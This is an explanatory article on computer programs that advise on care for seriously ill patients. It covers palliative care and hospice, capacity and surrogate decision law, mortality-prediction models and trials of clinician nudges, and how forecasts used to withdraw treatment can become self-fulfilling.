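# Machine advisers in the care of seriously ill patients: comfort, treatment and the patient's own wishes

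## Decisions in serious illness and the machines that now advise on them

Machine advisers in the care of seriously ill patients are computer programs that forecast the course of an illness, recommend treatments, answer questions about either, or estimate what a patient who can no longer speak would choose. Some hospitals run the forecasting programs every day, but the programs that estimate patients' wishes are still prototypes.

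A seriously ill patient may have to decide whether to start another course of chemotherapy, or a family and a doctor may have to decide how long to keep a ventilator running. These decisions depend partly on medical facts, where a program trained on many thousands of records may well do better than a tired doctor. They also depend on what the patient cares about, and it is much less clear how a program can help with that.

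### Comfort and treatment

Palliative care relieves symptoms and distress in serious illness, at any stage and alongside treatment of the illness itself. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Palliative care* (2020) extends it to psychological, social and spiritual suffering and to the patient's family. Pain relief is a large part of the work, since an estimated 80% of people with cancer or AIDS, and 67% of those with cardiovascular disease or chronic obstructive lung disease, have moderate to severe pain at the end of their lives. By the same estimate, 56.8 million people need palliative care each year, and only about 14% of those in need receive it. Palliative care does most good when doctors consider it early, and trials in advanced cancer have found that early palliative care improves quality of life. One obstacle is the belief that it is only for the last weeks of life.

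Hospice is narrower than palliative care. It is comfort-focused care for people whom doctors expect to die within months, and in the United States a payment rule determines when it begins. CMS's *Hospice*, a page from the federal agency that runs Medicare (the public insurance that covers most older Americans), sets out the conditions. Doctors must certify that the patient has six months or less to live if the illness runs its normal course, and the patient must give up Medicare payment for other treatment of that illness. Under the terms in a Medicare leaflet, a hospice patient may go back to treatment. Still, an American entering hospice has to give up treatment for comfort care in a way that someone receiving palliative care does not, for reasons as much financial as medical.

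An intensive care unit has the staff and equipment to monitor patients continuously and take over the work of failing organs. A ventilator breathes for the patient, dialysis filters the blood when the kidneys can't, and drugs maintain blood pressure. These treatments are called life-sustaining when the patient would probably die without them, as is resuscitation after the heart stops.

Treatment often also makes the patient more comfortable. Radiotherapy can shrink a tumour that presses on a nerve, and a drug that clears fluid from the lungs may both prolong life and ease breathing. A brief on the International Cancer Control Partnership's website, the ICCP Portal, recommends palliative care alongside therapies meant to prolong life. But the brief also presents it as an alternative to life-sustaining treatment "of questionable value near the end of life", and in such cases comfort and treatment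 can conflict. A patient on a ventilator usually needs sedation and a tube down the throat. Late chemotherapy may add a few weeks of life, which the patient spends with nausea and hospital visits.

Intensive care in the United States has shifted somewhat towards comfort. HealthDay (2026) reported on a study by Anica Law and colleagues of 10.6 million Medicare patients over 65 who entered intensive care between 2011 and 2023. The share receiving palliative care rose from 6.8% to 14.8%, the share with an order not to attempt resuscitation from 10.6% to 24.9%, and the share leaving for hospice from 5.6% to 6.8%. The share dying in hospital changed little, from 16.0% to 15.0%. Law takes this as a sign that hospitals may be doing more to help patients at high risk of death choose comfort. That may be right, but we cannot tell from these trends how many patients made the choice themselves.

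### Two patients

Ruth, the first of two invented patients, is 67 and has lung cancer that has spread to her liver and bones. Two courses of drugs have stopped working. Her oncologist can offer a third, which might give her a couple more months but would probably make her tired and sick for much of that time. Ruth thinks clearly and knows that she is dying. She says that comfort matters more to her than extra months.

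Martin is 58. A lung infection has sent him into septic shock, in which the body's reaction to infection drives blood pressure dangerously low and organs begin to fail. He is on a ventilator and cannot speak. His kidneys are failing, so his doctors must soon decide about dialysis. He might recover well, survive with a lasting disability, or die regardless of treatment. He left no written instructions, and his sister, who visits every day, cannot remember him ever talking about what care he would want.

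### Who decides

Ruth's case is the simpler one in law because she has decision-making capacity, meaning she can understand, weigh and communicate a choice about her own treatment. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision by any means. Any one of these four inabilities is enough. Capacity is judged for a particular decision at a particular time, so a patient who can refuse a blood test in the morning may be unable to decide about surgery that night. Doctors must presume capacity unless the evidence shows otherwise on the balance of probabilities. They must take all practicable steps to help a patient decide before concluding that she cannot, and they may not infer incapacity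 merely because her decision seems unwise.

Ruth can refuse the third course of drugs, but her refusal should be informed. *Towards a European End-of-Life Regulation* (Orsini, Cioffi and colleagues, 2025) lists what European law generally expects a doctor to explain: the diagnosis, the nature of the treatment, its risks and benefits, the alternatives, and what will happen if she declines. In England, a competent refusal stands whether the reasons are rational, irrational or absent, according to *I don't need my patients' opinion to withdraw treatment* (2014), a comparison of English and French practice.

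Most consultations don't involve a flat refusal, and the usual ideal for them is shared decision-making. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) describes its simplest form, in which the doctor provides the information and the patient provides the values. The review also describes an interpretive model, in which the doctor helps the patient identify her values, and a deliberative model, in which they reason together. Ruth may need little more than the facts, but someone who learned yesterday that his cancer has come back may have no settled view of what he wants.

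Martin cannot take part in any of this, but he could have planned for it by making an advance directive, a statement of wishes for a time when he could no longer express them. AMA's *Advance Directives* (2022), part of the American Medical Association's code of ethics, defines these broadly. They may be oral or written, advisory or formal, and may cover values and goals as well as particular treatments. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives binding force to a much more specific kind of statement, an adult's refusal of a specified treatment, made in advance while he has capacity. If the refusal is valid and applicable, it has the same effect as if he had made it on the day the question arises. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. A refusal lapses if he later does something clearly inconsistent with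 it. It also does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances he did not foresee have arisen and would have changed his mind.

Countries differ in how firmly a patient's past wishes bind doctors. In Austria, Orsini and colleagues report, a doctor must respect a refusal even of treatment that medical science regards as life-saving. German courts have treated directives as binding since 2003, and if a directive does not fit the situation, the patient's representative must work out what the patient would have wanted from concrete indications. French doctors may set a directive aside if it is "manifestly inappropriate" or out of keeping with the medical situation. Italian law makes a similar exception, which also covers therapies that emerged after the patient signed. Under the older Danish rules that the comparison describes, a living will binds doctors in terminal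 illness but is only a guide after an accident or a cardiac arrest, so a man in Martin's state might have found his written wishes treated as advice. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025) reports that, outside psychiatry, the Netherlands and Switzerland, like Germany, hold doctors to an advance refusal even where it may shorten life.

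American constitutional law is more cautious about ending treatment for patients who have lost the capacity to decide than for those who still have it. In the Cruzan case of 1990, the U.S. Supreme Court recognised a competent person's liberty interest in refusing unwanted treatment, which courts must balance against the state's interests. But it allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence of an unconscious woman's own wishes before her family could stop her tube feeding.

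Without a directive, someone has to decide for Martin. The two main standards for doing so are substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen, and best interests, which means choosing what is best for him. Under the AMA's guidance on decisions for adult patients who lack capacity, the surrogate, who decides on the patient's behalf, should start with the patient's recorded preferences, his views about how life should be lived, and his attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures. The surrogate should use the best interests standard only when nobody knows the patient's values or can reasonably infer them. If there is no surrogate, the AMA directs the doctor to an ethics committee or similar resource.

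English law gives the sister a smaller role. Martin's doctors must consult her where that is practicable and appropriate, but she could refuse dialysis for him only if he had granted her a lasting power of attorney that expressly covers life-sustaining treatment. Otherwise the treating team decides based on his best interests. The government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* state that this is not a test of what the person would have wanted. His past and present wishes, beliefs and values all count, but the notes say no factor automatically takes priority. They add that doctors have no duty to continue life-sustaining treatment that is not in the patient's best interests.

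In practice, people applying either standard look for much the same evidence, such as what the patient said when his father was dying or whether he hated hospitals. The two standards can lead to different decisions when there is good evidence that the patient would not want what everyone else thinks is best for him. Suppose Martin had told several friends that he would rather die than live on dialysis, but his doctors expect him to adapt to it well, as many patients do. A surrogate applying substituted judgment should refuse dialysis. A doctor applying best interests must consider what he said very carefully but could, at least on the wording of the notes, still decide to treat him.

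### Three aims, one of them different

Three aims run through both cases: longer life, comfort, and the patient's own choice. It is tempting to think of them as three good things, to trade off against one another until the balance looks right. For the first two that is a fair picture. A rough way to write it is

*V* = *aL* + *bC*

where *V* is the value of a treatment to a patient, *L* is the life it will probably add, *C* is the comfort it brings (negative if it takes comfort away), and *a* and *b* are the weights on each. The third course of chemotherapy has a small positive *L* and a negative *C*. Whether it is worth having depends on *a* and *b*, and no quantity of medical data will supply those. Two patients with identical scans and identical forecasts can reasonably want opposite things.

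The patient's choice sets how much weight each of the other two aims gets. If it were instead a third term, a bonus for doing as the patient asks, a large enough gain in survival would always outweigh it. A doctor could then override Ruth's refusal whenever the drugs were good enough, which a competent patient's right to refuse rules out.

The formula is too simple, because people often want things that no fixed pair of weights can express. Ruth might accept a great deal of nausea to reach her granddaughter's wedding in May, but none afterwards. Patients can also choose only among treatments that doctors can properly offer, and doctors are not obliged to provide one that will not work. Finally, patients can choose badly, out of fear or because a forecast was far too hopeful. That is a strong reason to give Ruth better information, and perhaps more time, but a weak reason to let somebody else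 set her weights.

Martin's case is harder because nobody knows his wishes. English law also gives them some weight, as one consideration among several. Whoever decides about the dialysis must therefore estimate what he would have cared about, or rely on what most people would consider good for him, and be honest about which they are doing.

### Four kinds of machine adviser

The programs differ most usefully in what they output, since that determines which part of the decision they can inform.

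A forecasting program estimates a patient's risk of a particular outcome, such as a 40% chance of death within six months. Developers train it on the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. Related programs estimate the chance of readmission or warn that a patient on an ordinary ward is about to deteriorate. The estimated risk is relevant to *L*, but it is not a recommendation. Given a 40% risk, one doctor might ask about Ruth's wishes and another might try stronger drugs.

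The evidence of routine use is also strongest for forecasting. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026), Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues reviewed 121 studies published between 2015 and 2026 and found that 51 mainly predicted death or survival. Amara Nwosu, a palliative care researcher in England, says in *The potential and pitfalls of AI in palliative care* (2026) that programs already scan records for earlier identification of people who need specialist care. But the work had reached live use or a test inside clinical care in only 21 of the 121 studies, and in 80 the developers had tested their model only on data from the setting where they built it. These counts can miss some use, because a hospital can start using a forecast from its software supplier without publishing anything.

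The studies also cover diseases unevenly. Cancer was the subject of 43% of them, while few models were built specifically for heart failure, a leading reason people need palliative care. In 105 studies, the researchers did not address whether the model worked equally well for different groups of patients. A forecast that is accurate for the average patient in the training data may be inaccurate for Ruth or Martin.

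Treatment recommenders go further and rank the options. Ranking requires some weighting of *L* and *C*, so one is built in before the patient arrives, whether or not anybody discussed it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a commercial system that ranked cancer treatments by length of life and left out quality of life, in effect setting *b* to zero. For Ruth, that would put the third course of drugs above going home. In intensive care, researchers are developing programs that recommend doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs hour by hour for patients like Martin, but these remain experimental. The review by Zaidi and colleagues gives little indication of how common recommenders are, because it excluded studies that looked only at a specific treatment such as chemotherapy.

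Conversational advice comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text in reply to what the user types. Ruth or her oncologist could describe her illness to one and ask whether the chemotherapy is worth it. The answer may fluently combine a forecast, a recommendation and some questions about her wishes, which makes it hard to tell where the weight given to each consideration came from. Nwosu notes that such tools can summarise complex medical data and suggest treatment plans, and wants human experts to verify their output.

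Large language models have become available to seriously ill patients much faster than researchers have tested them in this setting. Anyone with a phone can consult a general chatbot, and the National Academies' *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026), an American webinar series scheduled for October, covers both tools that converse with patients and tools used during consultations. Yet only a handful of the studies that Zaidi and colleagues found used large language models, mainly to identify symptoms or records of patients' goals in clinical notes. These models are still experimental as a source of advice on whether to continue treatment, however many people already use them that way.

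A patient preference predictor estimates what a patient without capacity would choose, which a forecast does not do. It is intended for situations like Martin's. Researchers have proposed versions that draw on what similar people say they would want, and personalised ones that draw on a patient's own writings and records, but none is in routine use.

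## Forecasts of death as prompts for conversation and as grounds for stopping treatment

When a program forecasts that a patient is likely to die, a doctor can treat the forecast as a reminder to ask the patient what she wants from the time she has left, or as a reason to take her off a ventilator. The software may be identical in both cases, but the harm from a wrong forecast differs. The patient who was asked about her wishes has had an awkward half-hour, while the patient taken off the ventilator could die when she might have lived.

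### From a health record to a risk score

To build a mortality model, developers take each past patient's record as it stood on a certain day, note whether the patient was dead six months later, and have a program search for the combinations of entries that best distinguish those who died from those who lived. Parikh, Manz and colleagues did this with 26,525 cancer patients in one large American health system (*Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, 2019).

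*Oncologist phenotypes and associations with response to a machine learning-based intervention* describes the model that the University of Pennsylvania later used in its cancer clinics. The model's inputs are demographic details, other illnesses, and the results of laboratory tests and some electrocardiograms. It uses a method called gradient boosting. The program builds a small decision tree, which sorts patients by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a blood protein is below a certain level. It then builds a second tree to correct the errors of the first, then a third, and so on for many rounds. The trees are added together to give each patient a number between 0 and 1, which doctors read as the chance of death within six months. The inputs do not include whether a patient sleeps at night or wants more chemotherapy.

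Researchers check whether the scores rank patients correctly, which they call discrimination. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020) measured AUCs from 0.84 to 0.89 for a Duke University model that predicts death in hospital, using 75,247 hospitalisations.

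They also check calibration, which is whether the numbers can be taken at face value. Among patients with a score of 30%, about 30% should die. Formally, a model *f* is calibrated if

E[*Y* | *f*(*X*) = *α*] = *α*

for every score *α* that it gives, where *X* is the patient's data and *Y* is 1 for death and 0 for survival. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If someone halved every score, the ranking and the AUC would stay exactly the same, but a patient with a real risk of 40% would now appear to have a risk of 20%.

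To act on the scores, a hospital has to pick a threshold and flag everyone above it. Some flagged patients will survive (false positives) and some unflagged ones will die (false negatives). The Pennsylvania clinics flagged anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. The long-term results of their trial, by Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, give these counts:

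| | Died | Alive at the end of follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 795 | 1,466 | 2,261 |
| Not flagged | 622 | 17,623 | 18,245 |

About 35% of the flagged patients died, and 622 of the 1,417 deaths (44%) were among patients without a flag. The counts run to the end of the study rather than to exactly six months for each patient, so they are only a rough guide to the model's errors.

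Whether errors on this scale matter depends on what a flag leads to. Suppose that acting on a flag does an amount of good *B* if the patient really will die soon, and an amount of harm *H* if she will not. At a risk of *p*, acting is worthwhile on average when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

A 10% threshold for starting a conversation implies that missing one is nine times as bad as having a needless one. That seems reasonable, since most people lose little by having the conversation a year too early. For withdrawing a ventilator, *H* is the death of someone who would have lived. Anyone who considers such a death 99 times as bad as keeping a dying patient on the ventilator for another week should want a predicted risk of at least 99% before withdrawing it. The median predicted risk among flagged patients in Pennsylvania was about 35%.

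Even a model with good discrimination produces many false positives, because most patients survive and a small error rate among them adds up to a lot of people. *Utilizing a machine learning mortality model to increase serious illness conversations* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes the model used in a later Duke trial. Its developers expected 25% of the patients flagged at their threshold to die within 30 days and 56% within six months. In the trial's first half-year, 46 of 190 flagged patients (24%) died within 30 days, close to the forecast, which means about three-quarters were still alive a month after being flagged.

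### Prompting doctors to talk

The argument for giving doctors these forecasts starts with how poor their own are. Oncologists identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six months to a year, according to research cited in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020), and most people with cancer die without a documented discussion of their goals. An oncologist who expects a patient to live another two years will see no hurry to ask about hospice. A program can score every patient on next week's list, including those whose doctors are too hopeful.

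Manz and colleagues tested this in nine Pennsylvania cancer clinics in 2019, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which all the clinics began with usual care and two more groups of clinicians, in random order, moved to the new system every four weeks until every clinic had it. This let the researchers compare the new system with usual care during the same weeks.

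Every Thursday the model scored all patients with an appointment in the following week. Each clinician received an email comparing their number of serious illness conversations with their colleagues' numbers. The email linked to a list of up to six patients with the highest predicted risk, described only as people who might benefit from a conversation. Clinicians who had not opted out also received a text reminder on the morning of the appointment. All the clinicians had already trained in a standard guide to such conversations.

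Conversations took place in 3.6% of encounters with high-risk patients under usual care and in 15.2% with the prompts. Across all patients, the rate rose from 1.3% to 4.6%. Manz and colleagues found that the increase lasted over 40 weeks. In their data on 20,506 patients, the rate rose from 3.4% to 13.5% of encounters with high-risk patients. It also rose from 0.9% to 3.0% for patients the model had not flagged, perhaps because clinicians got into the habit of thinking about prognosis. The effect was somewhat larger among patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. These patients have historically had fewer of these conversations.

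These are large relative increases from a very low base. Even with the prompts, more than 86% of high-risk encounters had no recorded conversation. Among patients who died, the share with a recorded conversation rose from 19.5% to 31.4%. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the forecast from that of the emails and texts. A weekly reminder based on a simpler list, such as all patients whose cancer has spread, might have done nearly as well, but the trial did not test one.

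A later experiment, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, compared nudges in 4,450 high-risk patients. Prompting both clinician and patient increased documented conversations only marginally compared with an active control, which suggests that further prompting brings diminishing returns.

*Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning* (Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) reports Duke's trial, which randomised 70 physicians on general hospital wards. Half received an email and a page whenever the model flagged one of their newly admitted patients. Among 314 flagged patients, the trial physicians documented a planning conversation for 34.7% of those in the notified group and 19.6% of those in the other. But when the researchers counted notes by any clinician, the figures were 52.8% and 42.8%, and the difference was not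 statistically significant. Some of the extra conversations may have replaced ones that a colleague would have had. The trial was small, and this second result is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a doubling of the odds of a documented conversation.

### What changed in the patients' care

A documented conversation is only a stand-in for what patients get out of it. The Pennsylvania researchers therefore looked at the care of patients who died, and Manz and colleagues reported these figures:

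| Outcome among patients who died | Usual care | With prompts | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% | 0.25 (0.11–0.57) |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% | 1.72 (0.70–4.24) |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% | 1.04 (0.54–1.98) |
| Hospice before death | 59.6% | 60.6% | 1.42 (0.78–2.59) |

Only the first of these changed significantly. Patients who entered hospice stayed about as long as before, an average of 26 days compared with 24. The intervals are wide, so real effects in either direction remain possible.

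The result for late chemotherapy should also be read with caution. The raw rate fell by less than three percentage points, from 24 of 231 patients to 72 of 957, an odds ratio of about 0.7. The much stronger odds ratio of 0.25 appears only after adjustment for clinic and calendar period. This adjustment is appropriate in a stepped-wedge trial, because the treated patients come from later weeks, but an estimate that changes so much under adjustment is less secure than its narrow-looking interval suggests. Among the flagged patients, the only ones the prompts were about, the rate fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, which was not quite significant.

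A trial in Tennessee, reported in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), gives the finding some support. The trial tested more than a reminder to talk. In seven of 15 community clinics, an algorithm's flag triggered a referral to a palliative care specialist unless the oncologist opted out within 48 hours and gave a reason. A nurse then telephoned the patient to offer a visit. Oncologists let about 90% of the referrals stand, and 63% of those patients accepted. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients had completed a palliative care visit, against 8.3% in the comparison clinics. Among the patients who died, 6.5% (6 of 92) had cancer drugs in their last two weeks, against 16.1% (14 of 87) in the comparison clinics, though these numbers are small. Survival did not differ between the groups, so there was no sign that the shift away from late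 treatment shortened lives.

The Tennessee researchers, unlike those in Pennsylvania, also asked patients how they were. They found no gain in quality of life or in whether patients felt heard and understood. Only about half of those who had answered at the start did so again at 24 weeks, partly because so many had died. Patients also typically had about three visits, fewer than in some of the earlier trials where palliative care improved quality of life. The visits may still have helped, but nobody can yet claim that this kind of automatic referral made patients feel better.

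The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota tested a program for hospital patients in 12 nursing units between August 2019 and November 2020. *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral*, by Wilson, Ramar and colleagues, compares usual care with care in which a palliative consultation was recommended when the program predicted a need for one. The rate of consultations was 1.44 times as high with the program, and the odds of readmission were 25% lower within 60 days and 28% lower within 90 days.

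News coverage has reported the reduction in odds as an equal percentage reduction in readmissions, which overstates the effect. If 30% of patients normally came back within 60 days, odds 25% lower would bring that to about 24%, a reduction of roughly a fifth. Wilson and colleagues call the readmission evidence exploratory, and they analysed only 1,717 of the 2,544 patients they had randomised. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI 'heat map' driving Mayo's palliative care expansion* adds that the trial improved quality of life, but the trial's abstract does not list that as an outcome. Avoiding a readmission may be good for the patient, but it may also mean that he died at home sooner or went without treatment he wanted.

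The setting may have helped as well. *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*, the trial's protocol, reports that the researchers chose units with existing working relationships with palliative medicine. Jacob Strand, Mayo's head of palliative care, told Becker's Hospital Review that clinicians were sceptical when a recommendation arrived without such relationships in place.

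Results at other hospitals have been weaker. *Machine Learning for Targeted ACP in Cancer Patients* (2024) compared a Duke cancer unit before and after it began emailing clinicians about high-risk patients. Documented conversations increased, but care at the end of life did not change. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, a much larger planned trial will randomise 48 hospitals and enrol more than 78,000 seriously ill inpatients whose predicted risk of dying within a year is at least 70%.

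On present evidence, prompts lead doctors to hold and record more conversations and to refer more patients, and they probably reduce chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life. That is valuable for someone like Ruth, who might otherwise start a third course of drugs because nobody asked what she wanted. The evidence that patients suffer less as a result is much weaker.

### Whether a high risk of death means a need for palliative care

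The Pennsylvania and Duke prompts are all based on the assumption that the patients most likely to die are the ones who most need the conversation or the referral. This assumption is convenient for developers because hospitals record deaths reliably, which gives them a clear outcome to train on, whereas pain, fear and a husband's exhaustion at home are recorded patchily or not at all.

The scarcity of palliative care specialists is also a serious argument for the premise, because a hospital that cannot send them to every patient has to choose who sees them first. Prognosis is a reasonable way to judge urgency, even if it is a poor guide to how much a patient is suffering, since someone with four months to live cannot wait six months for an appointment.

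Palliative care is meant for any stage of serious illness, and people's needs do not rise in proportion to their risk of death. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for designers of these tools, describes a late, steep decline in cancer, repeated crises in organ failure, and slow decline in frailty and dementia. A woman with heart failure might be breathless every night, frightened, and likely to live another three years. A six-month mortality model would be right to give her a low score, but she would still need help more than a comfortable man with a month to live whose hospice place is already arranged.

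Weissman, Greer and Temel (2024), in *Use of machine learning to optimize referral for early palliative care*, objected to a program that identified patients with advanced cancer at risk of dying within a year. They argued that referral based only on expected survival probably excludes people who would benefit from palliative care starting at diagnosis, however long they live.

*Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction* describes a Boston test of using mortality forecasts to prompt conversations. The researchers gave 20 primary care doctors lists of their own patients with serious chronic illness. A mortality tool had rated roughly half of these patients as having at least a 50% chance of dying within a year, but the doctors did not know which ones. The doctors said whether each patient needed a serious illness conversation.

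| | Doctor saw a need | Doctor saw no need |
|---|---|---|
| Tool rated high risk | 123 | 22 |
| Tool rated low risk | 56 | 83 |

When the tool flagged a patient, the doctor agreed 85% of the time that a conversation was needed. The doctor also saw a need for one in 56 of the 139 patients (40%) the tool did not flag. The tool was therefore useful for prompting conversations, but poor at identifying patients who didn't need one.

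The flag was less informative about what else to do. Among the 123 patients on whom doctor and tool agreed, the doctors thought 95% would benefit from planning future care, but only 28% needed a palliative care specialist and 14% a discussion of hospice. Automatically referring everyone above the threshold to a specialist would therefore have sent many people to a service their own doctor thought they didn't need. The study was small, fewer than a third of the doctors took part, and it measured need by doctors' opinions without asking the patients. Doctors may also judge the need for a conversation partly by how soon they expect the patient to die, which would by itself produce some of the agreement with the tool.

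As an alternative, several tools now try to identify need directly. The Tennessee program scored patients on risk factors taken from national palliative care guidelines and used no machine learning. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the current Mayo program flags pain, strain on caregivers, psychosocial needs and conversations about goals, and a member of the palliative care team monitors its output and adjusts for how busy the service is. *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care* evaluates a tool that combines patient-reported symptoms with prognosis and the complexity of the case.

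Their results so far are mixed. Contact with palliative care increased in both the Mayo and Tennessee trials. The referral rate barely changed with the symptom-based system (21% of 190 patients within 24 weeks after its introduction, against 20% of 190 before), although referrals came earlier in breast and prostate cancer. Fewer patients went into hospital afterwards (16% against 27%), but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the tool was the reason. No trial has yet compared a need-based tool with a mortality model in the same patients.

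Trying to predict need can also miss patients who need help. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that the Tennessee score could use very little patient-reported information beyond screening for depression and distress, and may have missed people with bad symptoms or struggling caregivers. A model trained on past palliative consultations as a measure of need will instead predict whom doctors would have referred, and will repeat their omissions. Ruth is the best source on whether she is in pain, and a short questionnaire at each visit might add more information than another hundred laboratory values.

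A mortality forecast is a decent prompt for a conversation, provided no one assumes that an unflagged patient needs nothing. Its errors do little harm because the next step is to ask the patient, who can correct them.

### When a forecast supports stopping treatment

Martin cannot correct anything. Suppose that on his fourth day in intensive care a model puts his risk of dying in hospital at 80%, and his doctors are wondering whether dialysis would only prolong his death. The forecast is relevant because four in five patients like him will die with a tube in the throat, whatever the staff do, and it would be good to spare them some of that. Doctors make such judgments without software every day and are often too pessimistic or too optimistic. A well-tested model could help them avoid both errors.

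Stopping treatment because a model forecasts death makes the forecast come true. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to die. With full treatment, 80 would die and 20 would go home, so the flag would be right 80% of the time. The doctors are impressed by this and withdraw life-sustaining treatment from all 100, and all 100 die. The hospital's records now show that the flag was right 100% of the time, and they don't distinguish the 20 patients who would have lived from the other 80.

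Recorded accuracy rises even if doctors withdraw treatment from only some of the flagged patients. If they withdraw it from a fraction *w*, chosen without regard to who would have survived, the recorded accuracy is 80% + 20% × *w*. Withdrawing treatment from half of 100 flagged patients gives 90% and causes ten avoidable deaths. An administrator who saw the figure rise from 80% to 90% over a year would probably conclude that the model was improving.

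The AUC rises as well. If there are another 100 patients whom the model does not flag, and 10 of them die despite treatment, the AUC for this simple flag is about 0.85 before the change and about 0.95 after the hospital withdraws treatment from every flagged patient. The model is the same, but the death rates of the flagged and unflagged groups now differ more because the hospital has stopped treating the flagged group.

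*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general theory. It considers a hospital that used to treat everyone (or no one) and now treats only patients whose predicted outcome is above some threshold. It calls the model self-fulfilling if its AUC after this change is at least as high as before, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old policy. The main result is that a model can be both. Its accuracy on the old records does not affect whether this happens, so a model can pass every test before its introduction and still do harm.

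Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical example close to Ruth's situation. A hospital wants to spare dying cancer patients the side effects of palliative radiotherapy when they have little to gain from it, so it treats only those a model expects to survive longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and those patients don't get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore withholds radiotherapy from patients it would have helped and still gives it to those it helps least, yet the model's predictions look more accurate than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients with a poor outlook too aggressively.

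In simulations, this kind of harm appeared even when treatments worked on average and their effects did not differ greatly between patients. In some settings, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients were worse off.

Whether a rising AUC is good or bad depends on what the hospital did before. If it used to treat everyone and now uses the model to restrict treatment to patients with a good outlook, a rise is a sign of harm and a fall is a sign of benefit. If the model leads doctors to give a helpful treatment to high-risk patients who previously went untreated, a fall is good news, because some of the patients it predicted would do badly have been saved. Switching the model off because of that fall would be a mistake. These rules hold in a simplified setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a uniform policy beforehand, and an actual intensive care unit is more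 complicated.

Calibration offers limited protection. In the worked example, a calibrated model would have given the flagged patients a risk of 80%, but after the withdrawals 100% of them died, a mismatch that a calibration check would reveal. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is calibrated both before and after it begins to guide treatment, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment made no difference to the outcome. The danger is that a hospital will naturally take the mismatch to mean that the model has been underestimating risk, and retrain it on recent patients. The retrained model would give people like Martin a risk of 100%, and the case for withdrawing treatment would then look overwhelming.

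The theorem sometimes surprises people who think of calibration as the mark of a good model, but it does not count against the Pennsylvania prompts. Those aim to start a conversation, which can be valuable even if it doesn't change when the patient dies. A forecast used that way can still help bring about the death it predicts, if Ruth hears that she is likely to die within months, declines the drugs and dies a little sooner. The difference is that she made the choice herself, but she relied on the forecast to make it, so a figure inflated by earlier withdrawals of treatment would mislead her too.

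The problem can also be overstated. If none of the 100 flagged patients could have survived, withdrawing treatment would have caused no avoidable deaths and spared many of them days of futile treatment. That hospital's records would look identical to those of the hospital where 20 patients died who could have survived. Some of those 20 might also have survived in a condition they would have considered worse than death. If they had said so, stopping would have been right even though the forecast was wrong about them. Recorded accuracy is still not evidence for stopping treatment, which has to be justified by what treatment could achieve and what the patient would accept.

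### The experience with cardiac arrest

Doctors knew about this problem long before machine learning. Many people remain in a coma after their hearts are restarted, and doctors use reflexes, brain scans, blood markers and recordings of the brain's electrical activity to judge whether the brain will recover. A large share of those who then die in hospital die after doctors withdraw treatment because they expect severe brain damage. Studies of these tests usually count such a death as a correctly predicted bad outcome, even though the doctors who withdrew treatment often knew the test result.

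Registry studies have matched patients whose treatment stopped within the first three days with similar patients whose treatment continued. The results suggest that some of the first group would have survived with continued treatment, some of them with good function. Matching cannot account for everything a doctor saw at the bedside, so the true number is uncertain and may be lower. Researchers have also studied places where law or custom makes withdrawal rare. Some of the strongest signs of a poor outcome, such as no response in the brain's cortex when a doctor stimulates a nerve at the wrist, have largely proved reliable there. The self-fulfilling prophecy therefore weakens the evidence for these tests but does not make all of them wrong.

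In response, European and American guidelines advise doctors to wait, generally at least 72 hours, and to require agreement between several kinds of test. Both rules also apply to software. A model's score on Martin's first night should count for less than its score on his fifth day, and neither score should ever be the only reason for stopping treatment.

### Testing forecasts that change treatment

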